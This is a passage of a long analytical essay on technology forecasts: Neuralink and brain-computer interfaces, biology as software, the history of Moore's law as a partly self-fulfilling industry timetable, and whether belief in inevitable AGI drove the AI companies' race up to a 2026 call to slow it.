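Neuralink's participants are paralyzed or have lost their speech. They use the implant to move a cursor, type, draw and play games, and one has fed himself with a robotic arm. In July 2026 the company showed a participant driving an electric wheelchair, as the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reported in *420亿估值背后* (2026). Neuralink has also developed an implant for blind people that would send camera images to the brain, but Clubic reports that no one has received it.

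Researchers often measure these interfaces with a grid of N squares, in which the user has to move a cursor to the highlighted square and click. The data rate in bits per second is:

log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

On a grid of 1,025 squares, each correct click counts for log₂(1,025 − 1) = 10 bits, and each wrong click cancels a correct one. Someone who makes 54 correct clicks and 6 wrong ones in a minute scores 8 bits per second. In 2017 the best of three volunteers in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink says several of its participants have reached 8 to 10, and one has passed 10. The record has roughly tripled in nine years, whereas Kurzweil expected computing power to double every year.

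Typing speeds have also improved. One participant in a trial by the research group BrainGate typed 22 words a minute with 1.6 percent of them wrong, as Brown University reported in *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). That participant had a spinal cord injury and could still speak, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The other, who had ALS and could not speak, typed more slowly. Decoding attempted speech can be faster, as in the earlier case described in Stanford University's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*. Part of the accuracy in the BrainGate trial came from a language model that corrected the output, so the error rate doesn't measure how well the electrodes read the brain.

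An implant that matches an ordinary mouse is an enormous gain for someone who cannot move, but it offers nothing to a person who can already use a mouse, whose average score is also 8 to 10 bits per second. Musk hopes that implants will eventually let people communicate faster than they can speak or type. Kurzweil describes the smartphone as a barrier that slows people's access to AI. Both assume that hands and screens are the limit on people's speed. But the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue that deliberate human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whether people are typing or playing video games, although their senses take in vastly more. If they are right, the speed of a faster connection would mostly be limited by how quickly its user makes decisions.

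An interface might get around this limit by carrying something other than deliberate choices, such as images, or by sending information into the brain. In *Clinical Study*, the company Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second, but that figure comes from tests in sheep. It suggests that electrodes could carry more information, but doesn't show that a person could use it.

Some companies state a merger as their aim. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, has the long-term mission of "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". OpenAI, which Altman also runs, is both an investor and a research partner. Merge Labs raised $252 million in January 2026. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) links the company's creation to an expectation among investors that advanced AI will make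 people willing, or perhaps compelled, to augment their brains. Investors who expect this are thus funding an attempt to bring it about, though Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* notes that Merge Labs is still at an early stage of research.

In Silicon Valley, "the Merge" means the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Vance's *The Merge*, a profile of the first Neuralink recipient, Noland Arbaugh, describes him as having AI fused into his brain. This is an exaggeration, because Arbaugh's implant sends signals to a separate computer, where software decodes how he wants to move the cursor. A later prototype comes a little closer. Tesla Mag reports that a participant in Neuralink's speech trial can think "Hey Neuralink", followed by a task, and an AI agent will carry it out on his computer. This may be very convenient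 for him, but it works like a voice command that he doesn't have to say aloud, and the AI's processing remains separate from his thinking.

Kurzweil expects computing and biology to merge much further. In the 2030s, he expects microscopic robots to enter the brain through its smallest blood vessels and connect the cortex wirelessly to computers elsewhere, so that a person thinks partly with the brain and partly with those computers. In 2005 he expected such robots to be scanning brains from the inside during the 2020s. Nobody has built one that can do this, and Linden doubted that they would have room to move among the brain's cells.

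In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants people to inhale nanoparticles through the nose. A cap containing magnetic coils would use the particles to stimulate brain cells or read their activity. These particles would be much simpler than Kurzweil's robots, since the cap would control them from outside. Even so, Subsense is still experimenting on mice, and Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, describes the technology as years from being available, if it ever leaves the laboratory.

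Neuralink took ten years to go from its founding to a pivotal trial, even though other researchers had already put electrodes in people's brains. A device with no such history will probably take longer, and healthy customers should accept far less risk than patients with ALS. At present, machines are connected to a small number of brains to restore lost abilities. A general merger by the end of the 2030s, Kurzweil's deadline, looks unlikely.

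### Living matter as software

In 2000 Lanier predicted that biotechnology would face "decades of expensive software trouble". Its databases and modelling programs existed in separate "bubbles", and each required the world to conform to it. He expected the world to do so because the tools were valuable, and he expected tired researchers to keep moving data from one bubble to another.

Biologists have adapted to software, in one case by renaming human genes because Microsoft Excel kept turning names such as SEPT2 and MARCH1 into dates. In 2016, Mark Ziemann and colleagues found such errors in about a fifth of the genetics papers that came with gene lists in Excel files. The committee responsible for the names changed them four years later.

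Lanier was less accurate about areas where biologists had agreed on common formats. They had been depositing protein shapes in one shared archive since 1971, and AlphaFold's developers trained their network on that archive. He also wrote that nobody was creating a giant electronic brain from biological knowledge, but a model trained on trillions of letters of DNA comes fairly close to one. AI has probably advanced fastest in the parts of biology where people had already done the tedious work of making their data compatible, so its success there is a poor guide to how soon it will help with data like the mismatched records of a thousand hospitals.

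His prediction about cost has proved more accurate than his explanation for it. Reading a human genome now costs a few hundred dollars, while the project that read the first one cost billions. Changing a person's genes is still extremely expensive. Casgevy, the first approved treatment to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR, had a US list price of $2.2 million when regulators approved it for sickle cell disease in 2023. Better software would remove very little of the work this treatment requires. Doctors have to collect a patient's blood stem cells, send them away for editing, use chemotherapy to clear space in the bone marrow, and return the edited cells.

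In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor that they and their colleagues had made specifically for his mutation, which stopped his liver from clearing ammonia. A large team designed, tested and manufactured the editor in about six months. That is very fast for medicine, and it suggests that treatments for other single-letter errors in DNA could follow, though the liver is one of the easiest organs to reach through the blood. Software is still much quicker to change, since a programmer can correct a wrong letter, run the program and undo the change within a minute.

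This difference in testing time matters more than the difference in writing time. A programmer who runs one test a minute completes 480 in an eight-hour day. A biologist who takes a week to design, build and test each round would need more than nine years for 480 rounds. Testing thousands of variants in each round helps a lot, but she still can't use the results of one round until it ends. In people, a harmful side effect may take decades to appear.

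Biologists also work with a system that nobody wrote and that they only partly understand. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium with only 473 genes, after removing nearly everything it could live without, and they did not know what 149 of them did. So people can write a working genome, but they are far from being able to specify a new organism and expect it to work.

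Lanier found some comfort in the faults of software, which he called "the best insurance our species has for long term survival", because easier control over biology would also make it easier to create the engineered epidemics that Bill Joy feared. Evo 2's developers evidently worried about such uses, since they left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. Slow experiments still provide some protection, but they hinder people developing treatments more than people who want to do harm. Developers must show that a treatment works reliably and does not harm patients, whereas an attacker can skip most of that testing and may need only one success among hundreds of failures. People could therefore become able to do harm by reprogramming living matter long before they can easily reprogram it well.

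## Moore's law as a test case

Computer chips have improved at a nearly regular pace for about sixty years. Believers in a critical point often cite this as a trend that continues whatever individual people decide, while critics cite it as the best-known case of an industry making a forecast come true. The case is unusually easy to check, because the forecast contained numbers and Gordon Moore, who made it, helped run one of the chip companies for decades.

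People use the name "Moore's law" for several different predictions. Gordon Moore did not make the one that Lanier attacked, which is that computing speed for a given cost doubles about every year and a half.

### What Moore predicted

In 1964 Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he wrote an internal paper in which he drew a line through five points, for circuits developed between 1959 and 1964. The number of components on a chip had doubled every year. At that rate, chips would go from about 64 components to about 65,000 by 1975. The trade magazine *Electronics* published a version of the paper in April 1965. The museum also notes that Moore had written it partly to encourage Fairchild's customers to use the newest chips.

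Moore's graph showed the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, which was usually lower than the number engineers could fit. Processing a piece of silicon costs about the same however many components it holds, so adding more lowers the cost of each one. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it.

Suppose a chip costs $10 to make, and a chip with n components works with probability e^(−n/50). Each working component then costs 10/(n × e^(−n/50)) dollars on average. That is $1.22 with 10 components, 54 cents with 50, and $1.34 with 150, and the cost is lowest at 50. If engineers halve the rate of flaws, the lowest cost falls to 27 cents, at 100 components. Moore's forecast was therefore a claim about how quickly manufacturing would improve.

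Many customers doubted that integrated circuits would work, because only 10 to 20 percent of individual transistors did at the time. They reasoned that a circuit with eight transistors would work with probability 0.2⁸, or about once in 390,000 attempts. Chris Mack, a specialist in printing chips, explains their mistake in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. A flaw takes up space and can ruin several neighbouring transistors at once, so two transistors side by side run about the same risk as one.

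### A forecast that kept changing

In 1975 Moore, who had co-founded Intel, reviewed how the industry had kept up the yearly doubling. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and smaller components allowed about 32 times as many to fit in the same area. Together these changes explained a 640-fold increase in components per chip. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", such as removing wasted space between components.

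Intel was then preparing a memory chip called a charge-coupled device, or CCD, which packed its components with no wasted space. Moore concluded that clever design would soon yield no further gains, and that the doubling time would lengthen to two years. He expected further CCDs to keep up the old pace until about 1980.

The CCD memories failed, and Intel dropped the technology. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that radiation from the packaging could wipe out several stored bits at once. The slower pace began immediately. Moore wrote, "I knew too much". He had predicted the new doubling time correctly but misjudged when it would start, because he had relied on inside knowledge of a product that didn't work.

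People also changed what they were counting. Moore's 1975 graph plotted the most complex chips, whether or not they had the lowest cost per component. It had no points between 1965 and 1968, because he found no products from those years that came close to the limit. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted the graph in *Science* without explaining how Moore had chosen the chips, and the graph seemed to show almost twenty years of uninterrupted growth. Later writers applied the law to the density of memory chips, the number of transistors in a processor, the processor's speed, and finally the price of computing.

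The famous figure of 18 months came from the Intel executive David House, according to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*. He was predicting chip performance, which benefits both from having more transistors and from having faster ones. The choice of doubling time makes an enormous difference over several decades:

| Doubling time | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1,024 times | about 1.1 trillion times |
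| 18 months | about 100 times | about 107 million times |
| 24 months | 32 times | about 1 million times |
| 36 months | about 10 times | about 10,000 times |

Moore's law rarely appears to fail when people can choose the measure and the doubling time after seeing the results. Some of its reputation for accuracy comes from this freedom.

### How the forecast became a timetable

Moore wrote that the industry did not analyse its own pace at first, but then people noticed the pattern and "deliberately tried to continue it". Companies had a good reason to share a timetable, because no chip maker can move to smaller components without new printing machines, light-sensitive chemicals, masks and testing equipment, which come mostly from other companies. A chemical supplier that is ready two years before the printing machines has spent its money too early, and one that is two years late may lose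 its customers.

If a new generation of chips depends on ten suppliers, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all ten will be ready is only about 35 percent. Each supplier has to start years in advance, so it needs some idea of when the others will finish. A public forecast gives them all the same date to plan for.

In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Lécuyer (2020) argues that Moore used the law to manage research, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep pace with the law only if other companies developed the materials and equipment it needed, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They also established the national and international roadmaps, which set out what improvements chip makers would need and when.

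The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, published national roadmaps in the 1990s, and by the end of the decade experts from Europe and Asia had joined in producing an international one. It listed requirements, such as the width of the smallest features, for each of the next fifteen years or so. The editors marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so a university laboratory could see which problems it had to solve and by what year. Raj Gupta, who ran a company that supplied materials to chip makers, told The Technium that the roadmap specified the performance needed "and by which date".

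Roadmaps also affected how companies decided whether to build factories. A chip maker can estimate what a new factory will cost and earn, but the estimate depends on whether suppliers and customers make matching investments. Peter Miller and Ted O'Leary's study of this problem, *Mediating instruments and making markets* (2007), treats Moore's law and the roadmaps as "mediating instruments", which connect what scientists expect to achieve with what companies are willing to pay for. A finance director who cannot judge a new printing method can still see that the rest of the industry is planning for it.

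The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that steady technical trends persist partly because people expect them to. Engineers work where they expect progress, and their work produces some of that progress. He complained that economists studied the effects of Moore's law but treated the trend itself as a natural path whose causes were outside their subject.

The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to legislation that the industry has passed for itself. Cyrus Mody, another historian, describes this view in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?* but thinks the law is most like those of economics, such as supply and demand, which arise from the behaviour of many people. He writes that even chief executives are largely locked into Moore's law because they believe their collaborators and competitors are. This resembles driving on the left in Britain, which Biggs does not count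 as a self-fulfilling prophecy because drivers know why they all do it. Many chip makers also knew why they all followed Moore's law. Carver Mead, the engineer who named it, said it was "about human belief". Biggs's definition better fits the outsiders who mistook the industry's timetable for something like a law of physics.

The strongest evidence that awareness of the trend changed it comes from Moore himself. Chip makers had been introducing a new manufacturing process about every three years, and each one doubled the number of components per unit of area. Once they recognised this pattern, he wrote, they began moving to a two-year cycle "to get a bit ahead of the competition". Over twelve years, a three-year cycle increases density 16-fold, while a two-year cycle increases it 64-fold.

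### Whether competition would have been enough

Competition kept chip makers on schedule before there was a roadmap. American companies dominated the memory business in the 1970s, so if most of them were late with a new chip, the whole generation could be late. For the 64-kilobit generation, several of them tried advanced methods that they also hoped to use in the next generation, and ran into delays.

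Japanese companies had just completed a joint research programme with about $250 million from their government. They took the simpler approach of improving their existing designs, and reached the market almost two years before most of their American rivals. The first companies to mass-produce a memory chip could cut their costs quickly, so latecomers had higher costs and had to sell at already falling prices. By the time most of the American chips arrived, Japanese companies controlled the market for that generation.

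For this to happen, the companies only needed to see that customers would buy from whoever delivered first, whether or not they believed in Moore's law. Moore doubted that anybody had planned a business around his 1975 forecast, and it was only in the 1980s that people came to identify the law closely with the industry's pace. This history fits Dafoe's account of competition better than an explanation based on belief. But a supplier can't work out from competition alone which year to aim for, so the forecast could still have made the race better organised.

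Hard disks are a useful comparison. According to The Technium, IBM controlled the important patents and for decades increased the density of its disks by about 25 percent a year, because this rate protected its profits. Competitors then began improving faster, and around 1990 IBM raised its target to 60 percent. Over ten years, density grows about ninefold at 25 percent a year and about 110-fold at 60 percent. Physics had evidently allowed faster progress than IBM had chosen to make, but the company changed its target because of competition.

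### Tuomi's case against the law

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the researcher Ilkka Tuomi rejects both the believers' account and the usual critical one, arguing that the law "never was valid" and did not drive the industry. He calculated that transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then about every 33 months, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Studies available around 1990 found that the quality-adjusted price of computing was falling by 20 to 30 percent a year. At those rates, the price halves every 23 to 37 months, more slowly than the popular figure of 18 months.

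Tuomi's evidence rules out the 18-month version. By his figures, Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, so doubling every 18 months would have led to about 1.5 billion in 2000. The Pentium 4 had 42 million. The two-year version predicts about 52 million, so it was accurate over the three decades, but it was quite unreliable over any particular few years. In 1997 the Pentium II had fewer than half the transistors it predicts, and much of the late increase came from moving memory onto the processor chip.

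Memory chip density grew more steadily. Across 43 chips introduced between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, it fits a doubling time of about 26 months fairly well. That is close to Moore's second forecast, though memory chips were also the products the industry was trying hardest to keep on schedule.

Tuomi's claim that the law did not drive the industry is harder to establish, because even an inaccurate forecast can help people coordinate. The accounts by Moore and Lécuyer are good evidence that people did use this one.

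Tuomi is more persuasive about demand. Calculators, personal computers and then the internet gave chip makers reasons to produce more transistors, and they could not have created all these markets by believing in Moore's law. When demand fell in the mid-1980s, Intel abandoned its original memory business because it would have had to spend $400 million on new facilities with little prospect of profit.

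Moore remarked that many tasks took longer on his new computer than they had on a much slower one with older software. Lanier complained about this bloat, but it also gave people a reason to buy newer chips. Wasteful software may therefore have helped to finance the rapid hardware improvement that so impressed believers.

### Kelly's case that the curve came first

Kelly makes nearly the opposite objection, that the trend is too regular and too old for belief to explain it. He cites Kurzweil's curve, which goes back to about 1900, and hard disks, which began improving exponentially in 1956, decades before anyone named a law for them. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves showing that the cost of reading DNA was falling exponentially, some of his reviewers said they knew of no evidence for this, so the trend had continued without their belief.

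Around 2009, Kelly also asked why belief had not done the same for solar panels and batteries. The question is weaker now, because the prices of solar panels and lithium-ion batteries both fell by roughly nine tenths in the following decade as manufacturers built far more of them. But his point about physical limits is right. A solar cell that converts 20 percent of sunlight into electricity cannot double its efficiency three times, because it would then produce more energy than it receives.

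Chips had much more room for improvement, and for decades making them smaller improved almost everything at once. Robert Dennard of IBM worked out why. Suppose engineers reduce every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, to 70 percent:

1. Each transistor takes up 49 percent of its former area, so about twice as many fit on the chip.
2. Each one switches in about 70 percent of the time.
3. Each one uses about half the power, so twice as many need no more power in total.

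A company could therefore sell a faster chip with twice the transistors and no greater need for cooling, then repeat the process. Aircraft designers cannot do this, because a larger or faster aeroplane generally needs more energy. This explains why the expectation of progress led to large improvements in chips but had little effect on aircraft speeds.

Kelly accepts that money and laws can alter the rate of progress, but he thinks its direction is inevitable. Moore and Mead emphasise the people who choose the rate. These views are compatible, though Kelly goes further when he imagines a conspiracy to end Moore's law by announcing that it is over. He thinks one maverick would be enough to defeat it. But a maverick chip maker would still need somebody to build the machines that print the chips. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese company TSMC all invested in the Dutch manufacturer ASML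 to speed up development of its next machines, because even companies of their size depended on it.

### Before the belief and after it

The years before Moore's law became well known are the closest thing to a record of chip progress without belief in the law. By Moore's count, the number of components on a chip doubled every year from 1959 to 1975, faster than at any time since. Chip makers clearly didn't need a famous law to make exponential progress. But the faster early pace doesn't show that belief in the law later slowed them down, because early chips were extremely simple and the easiest improvements came first.

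*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. The smooth curve doesn't show this increase in human effort. Companies could have decided not to pay for it, and belief in the next doubling probably made them more willing to do so. The growing need for researchers is also evidence against using the curve as an example of self-sustaining improvement, even though each generation of computers helped to design the next.

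Belief in Moore's law could not keep processors getting faster. In the early 2000s, as parts of the transistor became smaller than 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), electrons leaked through transistors even when they were off. Engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage without making the leakage worse. If they shrink transistors to 70 percent of their previous length and width, twice as many fit in the same area, but at the same voltage and speed they use about 40 percent more power in total. Ordinary processors soon stopped getting much faster, although companies continued to put more transistors on them.

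Cost was another limit. Mack calculated in 2015 that for about a decade the area of a transistor had shrunk by roughly 25 percent a year, while the cost of manufacturing a given area had risen by 10 percent a year. The cost per transistor therefore fell by about 17 percent a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). If the area shrank by only 9 percent a year, the saving would disappear, since 1.10 × 0.91 is slightly more than 1. Chip makers might still be able to shrink transistors, but many customers would have little reason to pay for them.

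In July 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that the two-year cycle was getting closer to two and a half years (Fortune, 2015). Intel had expected to sell chips from its next process by about 2016 but did not sell them in large numbers until 2019. Belief in Moore's law and competition did not prevent the delay. No company had promoted the law more energetically than Intel, and Intel had a strong reason to keep up because TSMC was overtaking it.

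The forecasters who predicted a slowdown in Moore's law seem to have been responding to technical problems rather than causing them. The 2010 update of the international roadmap predicted slower growth from the end of 2013, and someone who thinks belief explains everything could cite this as evidence that confidence fell before progress slowed. But by 2010 leakage had been troubling engineers for years, and ASML's new printing method, which the industry had once hoped to use by 2004, was already late. It entered mass production only around 2019.

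Larger wafers show even more clearly that a shared expectation is not enough when the costs are too high. Chip makers cut chips from round slices of silicon called wafers, and in 2006 Moore described 450-millimetre wafers as the next standard size. Several large companies worked together on the change but gave up because it was too expensive for the expected benefit. The industry still uses 300-millimetre wafers.

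Whether Moore's law has ended depends on the version of the law. According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, considered it dead in 2022, while Intel's Pat Gelsinger disagreed. That year Nvidia introduced a processor with 80 billion transistors, ten times as many as its largest chip in 2015, so the count had doubled about every 25 months. But the newer chip was about a third larger and far more expensive, so this growth did not bring the steady fall in cost that Moore described in 1965.

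### What expectation contributed

Moore's law clearly meets the first of the three conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies used it to plan their work. It probably meets the second, since the move to a two-year cycle made denser chips available sooner. It meets the third only in part. Without the belief, companies would still have wanted smaller and cheaper transistors, but they would probably have reached particular generations later and wasted more investment. The belief affected the schedule of chip development much more than its direction, and only while physics and customers' budgets allowed it.

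The case also supports only part of Lanier's argument. A widely shared forecast helped make itself come true, but people continued to direct the work, writing detailed plans, arguing about them and revising them every few years. If they felt unable to depart from the predicted pace, it was mostly because a company that fell behind would lose money.

Chip makers showed that fierce rivals can agree on a timetable for fifteen years ahead, which is not what one would expect from Vinge's argument about competition. But their timetable largely enforced itself, because each company wanted to be at least as fast as the others. Using the same method to slow a technology down would be harder, because each member would have a reason to cheat. American memory makers learned how quickly a competitor could take advantage of a two-year delay.

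## Did belief in inevitable AGI create the AI race?

Chip makers used Moore's forecast to plan their own products, whereas the founders of the leading AI companies acted on a forecast about what other people would build. They thought AGI was probably coming whatever they did, and concluded that careful people should build it first. If that belief started the race, it is the largest example of the self-fulfilling prophecy that Lanier warned about. Some of the founders gave their reasons in private emails years before the huge investments of the 2020s, so their beliefs can be compared with what they did next.

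### What the founders wrote

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg has said that he formed his expectations about AGI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In 2011 he gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025). Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors, through the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference that Kurzweil had co-founded.

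Predicting an even chance of AGI by a certain date is different from claiming that AGI is inevitable. Suleyman came closer to claiming inevitability in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) complain that he sometimes treats technology as a single thing with a fixed fate, and at other times explains its growth by demand, costs and the incentives of chief executives. But he wrote the book thirteen years after DeepMind began, so it is poor evidence of why he helped start the company.

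The clearest statement is an email that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was "going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit and whose researchers could earn as much as at a start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. In June, Altman wrote that the mission would be "to create the first general AI" and that he would start with seven to ten people, according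 to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*.

O'Sullivan's view that talk of inevitability is a strategy for power doesn't fit this email very well, because Altman was writing privately and had no AI company to promote, though he was asking a rich man for help. Altman also drew a comparison with the Manhattan Project, which likewise began out of fear of a rival. But Google really was trying to build AGI, whereas Germany was not seriously trying to build an atomic bomb.

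By September 2017 the founders of OpenAI were negotiating over who would control it. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that one of its goals was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis might create one, but thought the structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they firmly committed to staying. He left the board in 2018. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at zero and wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis", according to The Tech Emails Files. In 2023 he founded another competitor, xAI.

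Anthropic's founders had also worked at OpenAI, and left to start the company in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a more cautious version of the argument. It bases the forecast on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. It grants that progress "might slow or halt", that the whole picture may be wrong, and that working on AI may have biased the company. Anthropic said it built advanced models itself because some dangers might appear only in them, so safety researchers needed access to them. A later Anthropic text, which kouteiheika quotes in a forum comment, describes a bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier.

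Believing that AGI was inevitable would not have been enough to lead any of these people to start a company. Many people in 2015 thought self-driving cars were inevitable and left it to others to fund them. To justify joining the race, a founder also had to believe that it mattered greatly who built AGI first, and that their own group would handle it better than the others. At most one of the competing groups can be right that it is the most careful, yet each new group added a competitor. Anthropic recognized this danger and wrote that it must try to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology.

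### What published texts can show

Fisher and Severini make nearly the same claim as Lanier. If AGI becomes inevitable, they write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. They reached this conclusion by dividing published arguments between "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", and examining what each side assumes about history and technology. They did not study how any company made its decisions.

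Belief in AGI can be mistaken for independent evidence that it is coming. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used surveys of experts to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had organised, and people who take AGI seriously were probably more likely to reply. Musk, who had the money to act on the belief, recommended the book on Twitter and said that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes".

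*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) closely compares the language of two essays by AI chief executives from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman wrote of a "path to the Intelligence Age", as though the destination already existed, and reduced decades of disputed research to the words "deep learning worked". Barkett argues that such language hides the choices of particular companies and investors. This is fair to Altman's essay but less so to Amodei's. The passage that Barkett treats as Amodei's most direct statement is a hedged claim about politics, that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

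Barkett accepts that this method cannot show how readers responded. The dates are a more serious problem for using the essays to explain the race. Microsoft had announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI more than a year and a half before either essay appeared, so the essays may have helped sustain the investment but can't have started it.

Belsunces Gonçalves, who also works from the statements of AGI's promoters, argues that the promise has lasted so long partly because nobody can show that AGI has failed while its meaning, uses and date all remain open. Backers of a medical device, by contrast, are disappointed if it does not work by the promised date. The idea that vagueness helps a promise last seems to contradict the experience of the nanotechnology companies that waited because broad promises gave them nothing definite to build. AI companies avoided that problem by also selling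 definite products, and Belsunces Gonçalves acknowledges that ChatGPT's success made the larger promise more believable.

Governments used similar language. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) studied policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that Bareis and Katzenbach found all four countries presenting AI as inevitable and disruptive, and that they argued such stories lock governments in, because promises have to be kept and investments have to produce returns. But a belief that all four countries share cannot explain why American and Chinese companies lead the race while French and German ones do not. The supply of capital and the size of existing technology companies probably explain more of this difference.

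In a 2018 paper, written before most of the investment in AI, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race was under way, because it might encourage developers to neglect safety and make cooperation harder. They were arguing that this was a risk and did not measure whether it had happened. O'Sullivan describes something very similar in today's companies, where "speed becomes safety" as each one justifies its haste by pointing to a less careful competitor.

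Texts are good evidence of what people said, when they said it and the reasons they gave, but not of what they would have done without the belief or whether somebody else would have taken their place. The order in which the money arrived is more helpful.

### When the money came

The rival explanation is that investors would have funded AI anyway, because the models kept improving and people wanted to use them. The table compares some of the main investments with the evidence investors had at the time.

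| Date | Investment | Results by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | A few million dollars for DeepMind | No product |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind for a reported £400 million | Neural networks that recognise images and learn simple video games |
| 2015 | $1 billion in pledges to OpenAI, of which donors paid roughly $135 million | No product |
| 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft for OpenAI | GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs |
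| January 2023 | $10 billion from Microsoft for OpenAI | Scaling laws, GPT-3 and ChatGPT |
| April 2025 | Up to $40 billion for OpenAI, from SoftBank and others | Billions of dollars in yearly revenue |

Belief alone attracted founders, talented researchers and modest sums, but OpenAI collected less than a fifth of what donors had pledged. Its founders chose a nonprofit structure and, by its own account, later realised they would have to change it to attract the capital they needed. The largest sums came after people had seen results.

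Microsoft's first billion-dollar investment in OpenAI is the hardest to classify. OpenAI had very little to sell in 2019, and both companies said they wanted to build AGI. But an internal email from that June, released in the US government's case against Google, shows that Microsoft's chief technology officer was worried about how far ahead Google was in training large models. One of his examples was Gmail's autocomplete, and a company can worry about falling behind on that without believing in AGI.

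The two explanations overlap, since people who believed in AGI produced some of the results that convinced investors. Several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws at OpenAI and, partly because of those laws, led the training of GPT-3. Without those believers, the same discoveries would probably have come somewhat later. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published evidence that models improve predictably with more data.

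The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the best evidence that beliefs about rivals changed the timing. Google had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but let few outsiders use it. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had wanted to release a chatbot quickly because they feared that rivals would do so first, though at least one of those rivals was holding back at the time. After ChatGPT came out, Google hurried to release its own chatbot, and Anthropic began to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

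This closely resembles the two-developer example, in which each company would rather wait but races because it does not trust the other to wait. It also suggests that if Altman's 2015 email had not led him and Musk to found OpenAI, Google might have kept its chatbot in the laboratory for another year or two. Google is unlikely to have kept it there for ten years when so many people were willing to pay for one. So belief in inevitable AGI probably started the race earlier and drew more companies into it, but useful products would have led to some kind of race even without that belief.

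### 2026 as a test

In 2026, several of the people in charge said they could slow the race. If it continued mainly because people thought nobody could slow it, it should have slowed after those statements.

Amodei's language changed during the year. In January he wrote of "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That month he also described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap", according to Quartz. In June he admitted that Anthropic and other safety advocates had been asking governments for measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls, which were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". This is good evidence for Winner's fear that people who expect to lose will ask for less, although Amodei may have judged the politics correctly.

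In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies to coordinate a slower pace and on governments to cooperate. He also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would match the promise about evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

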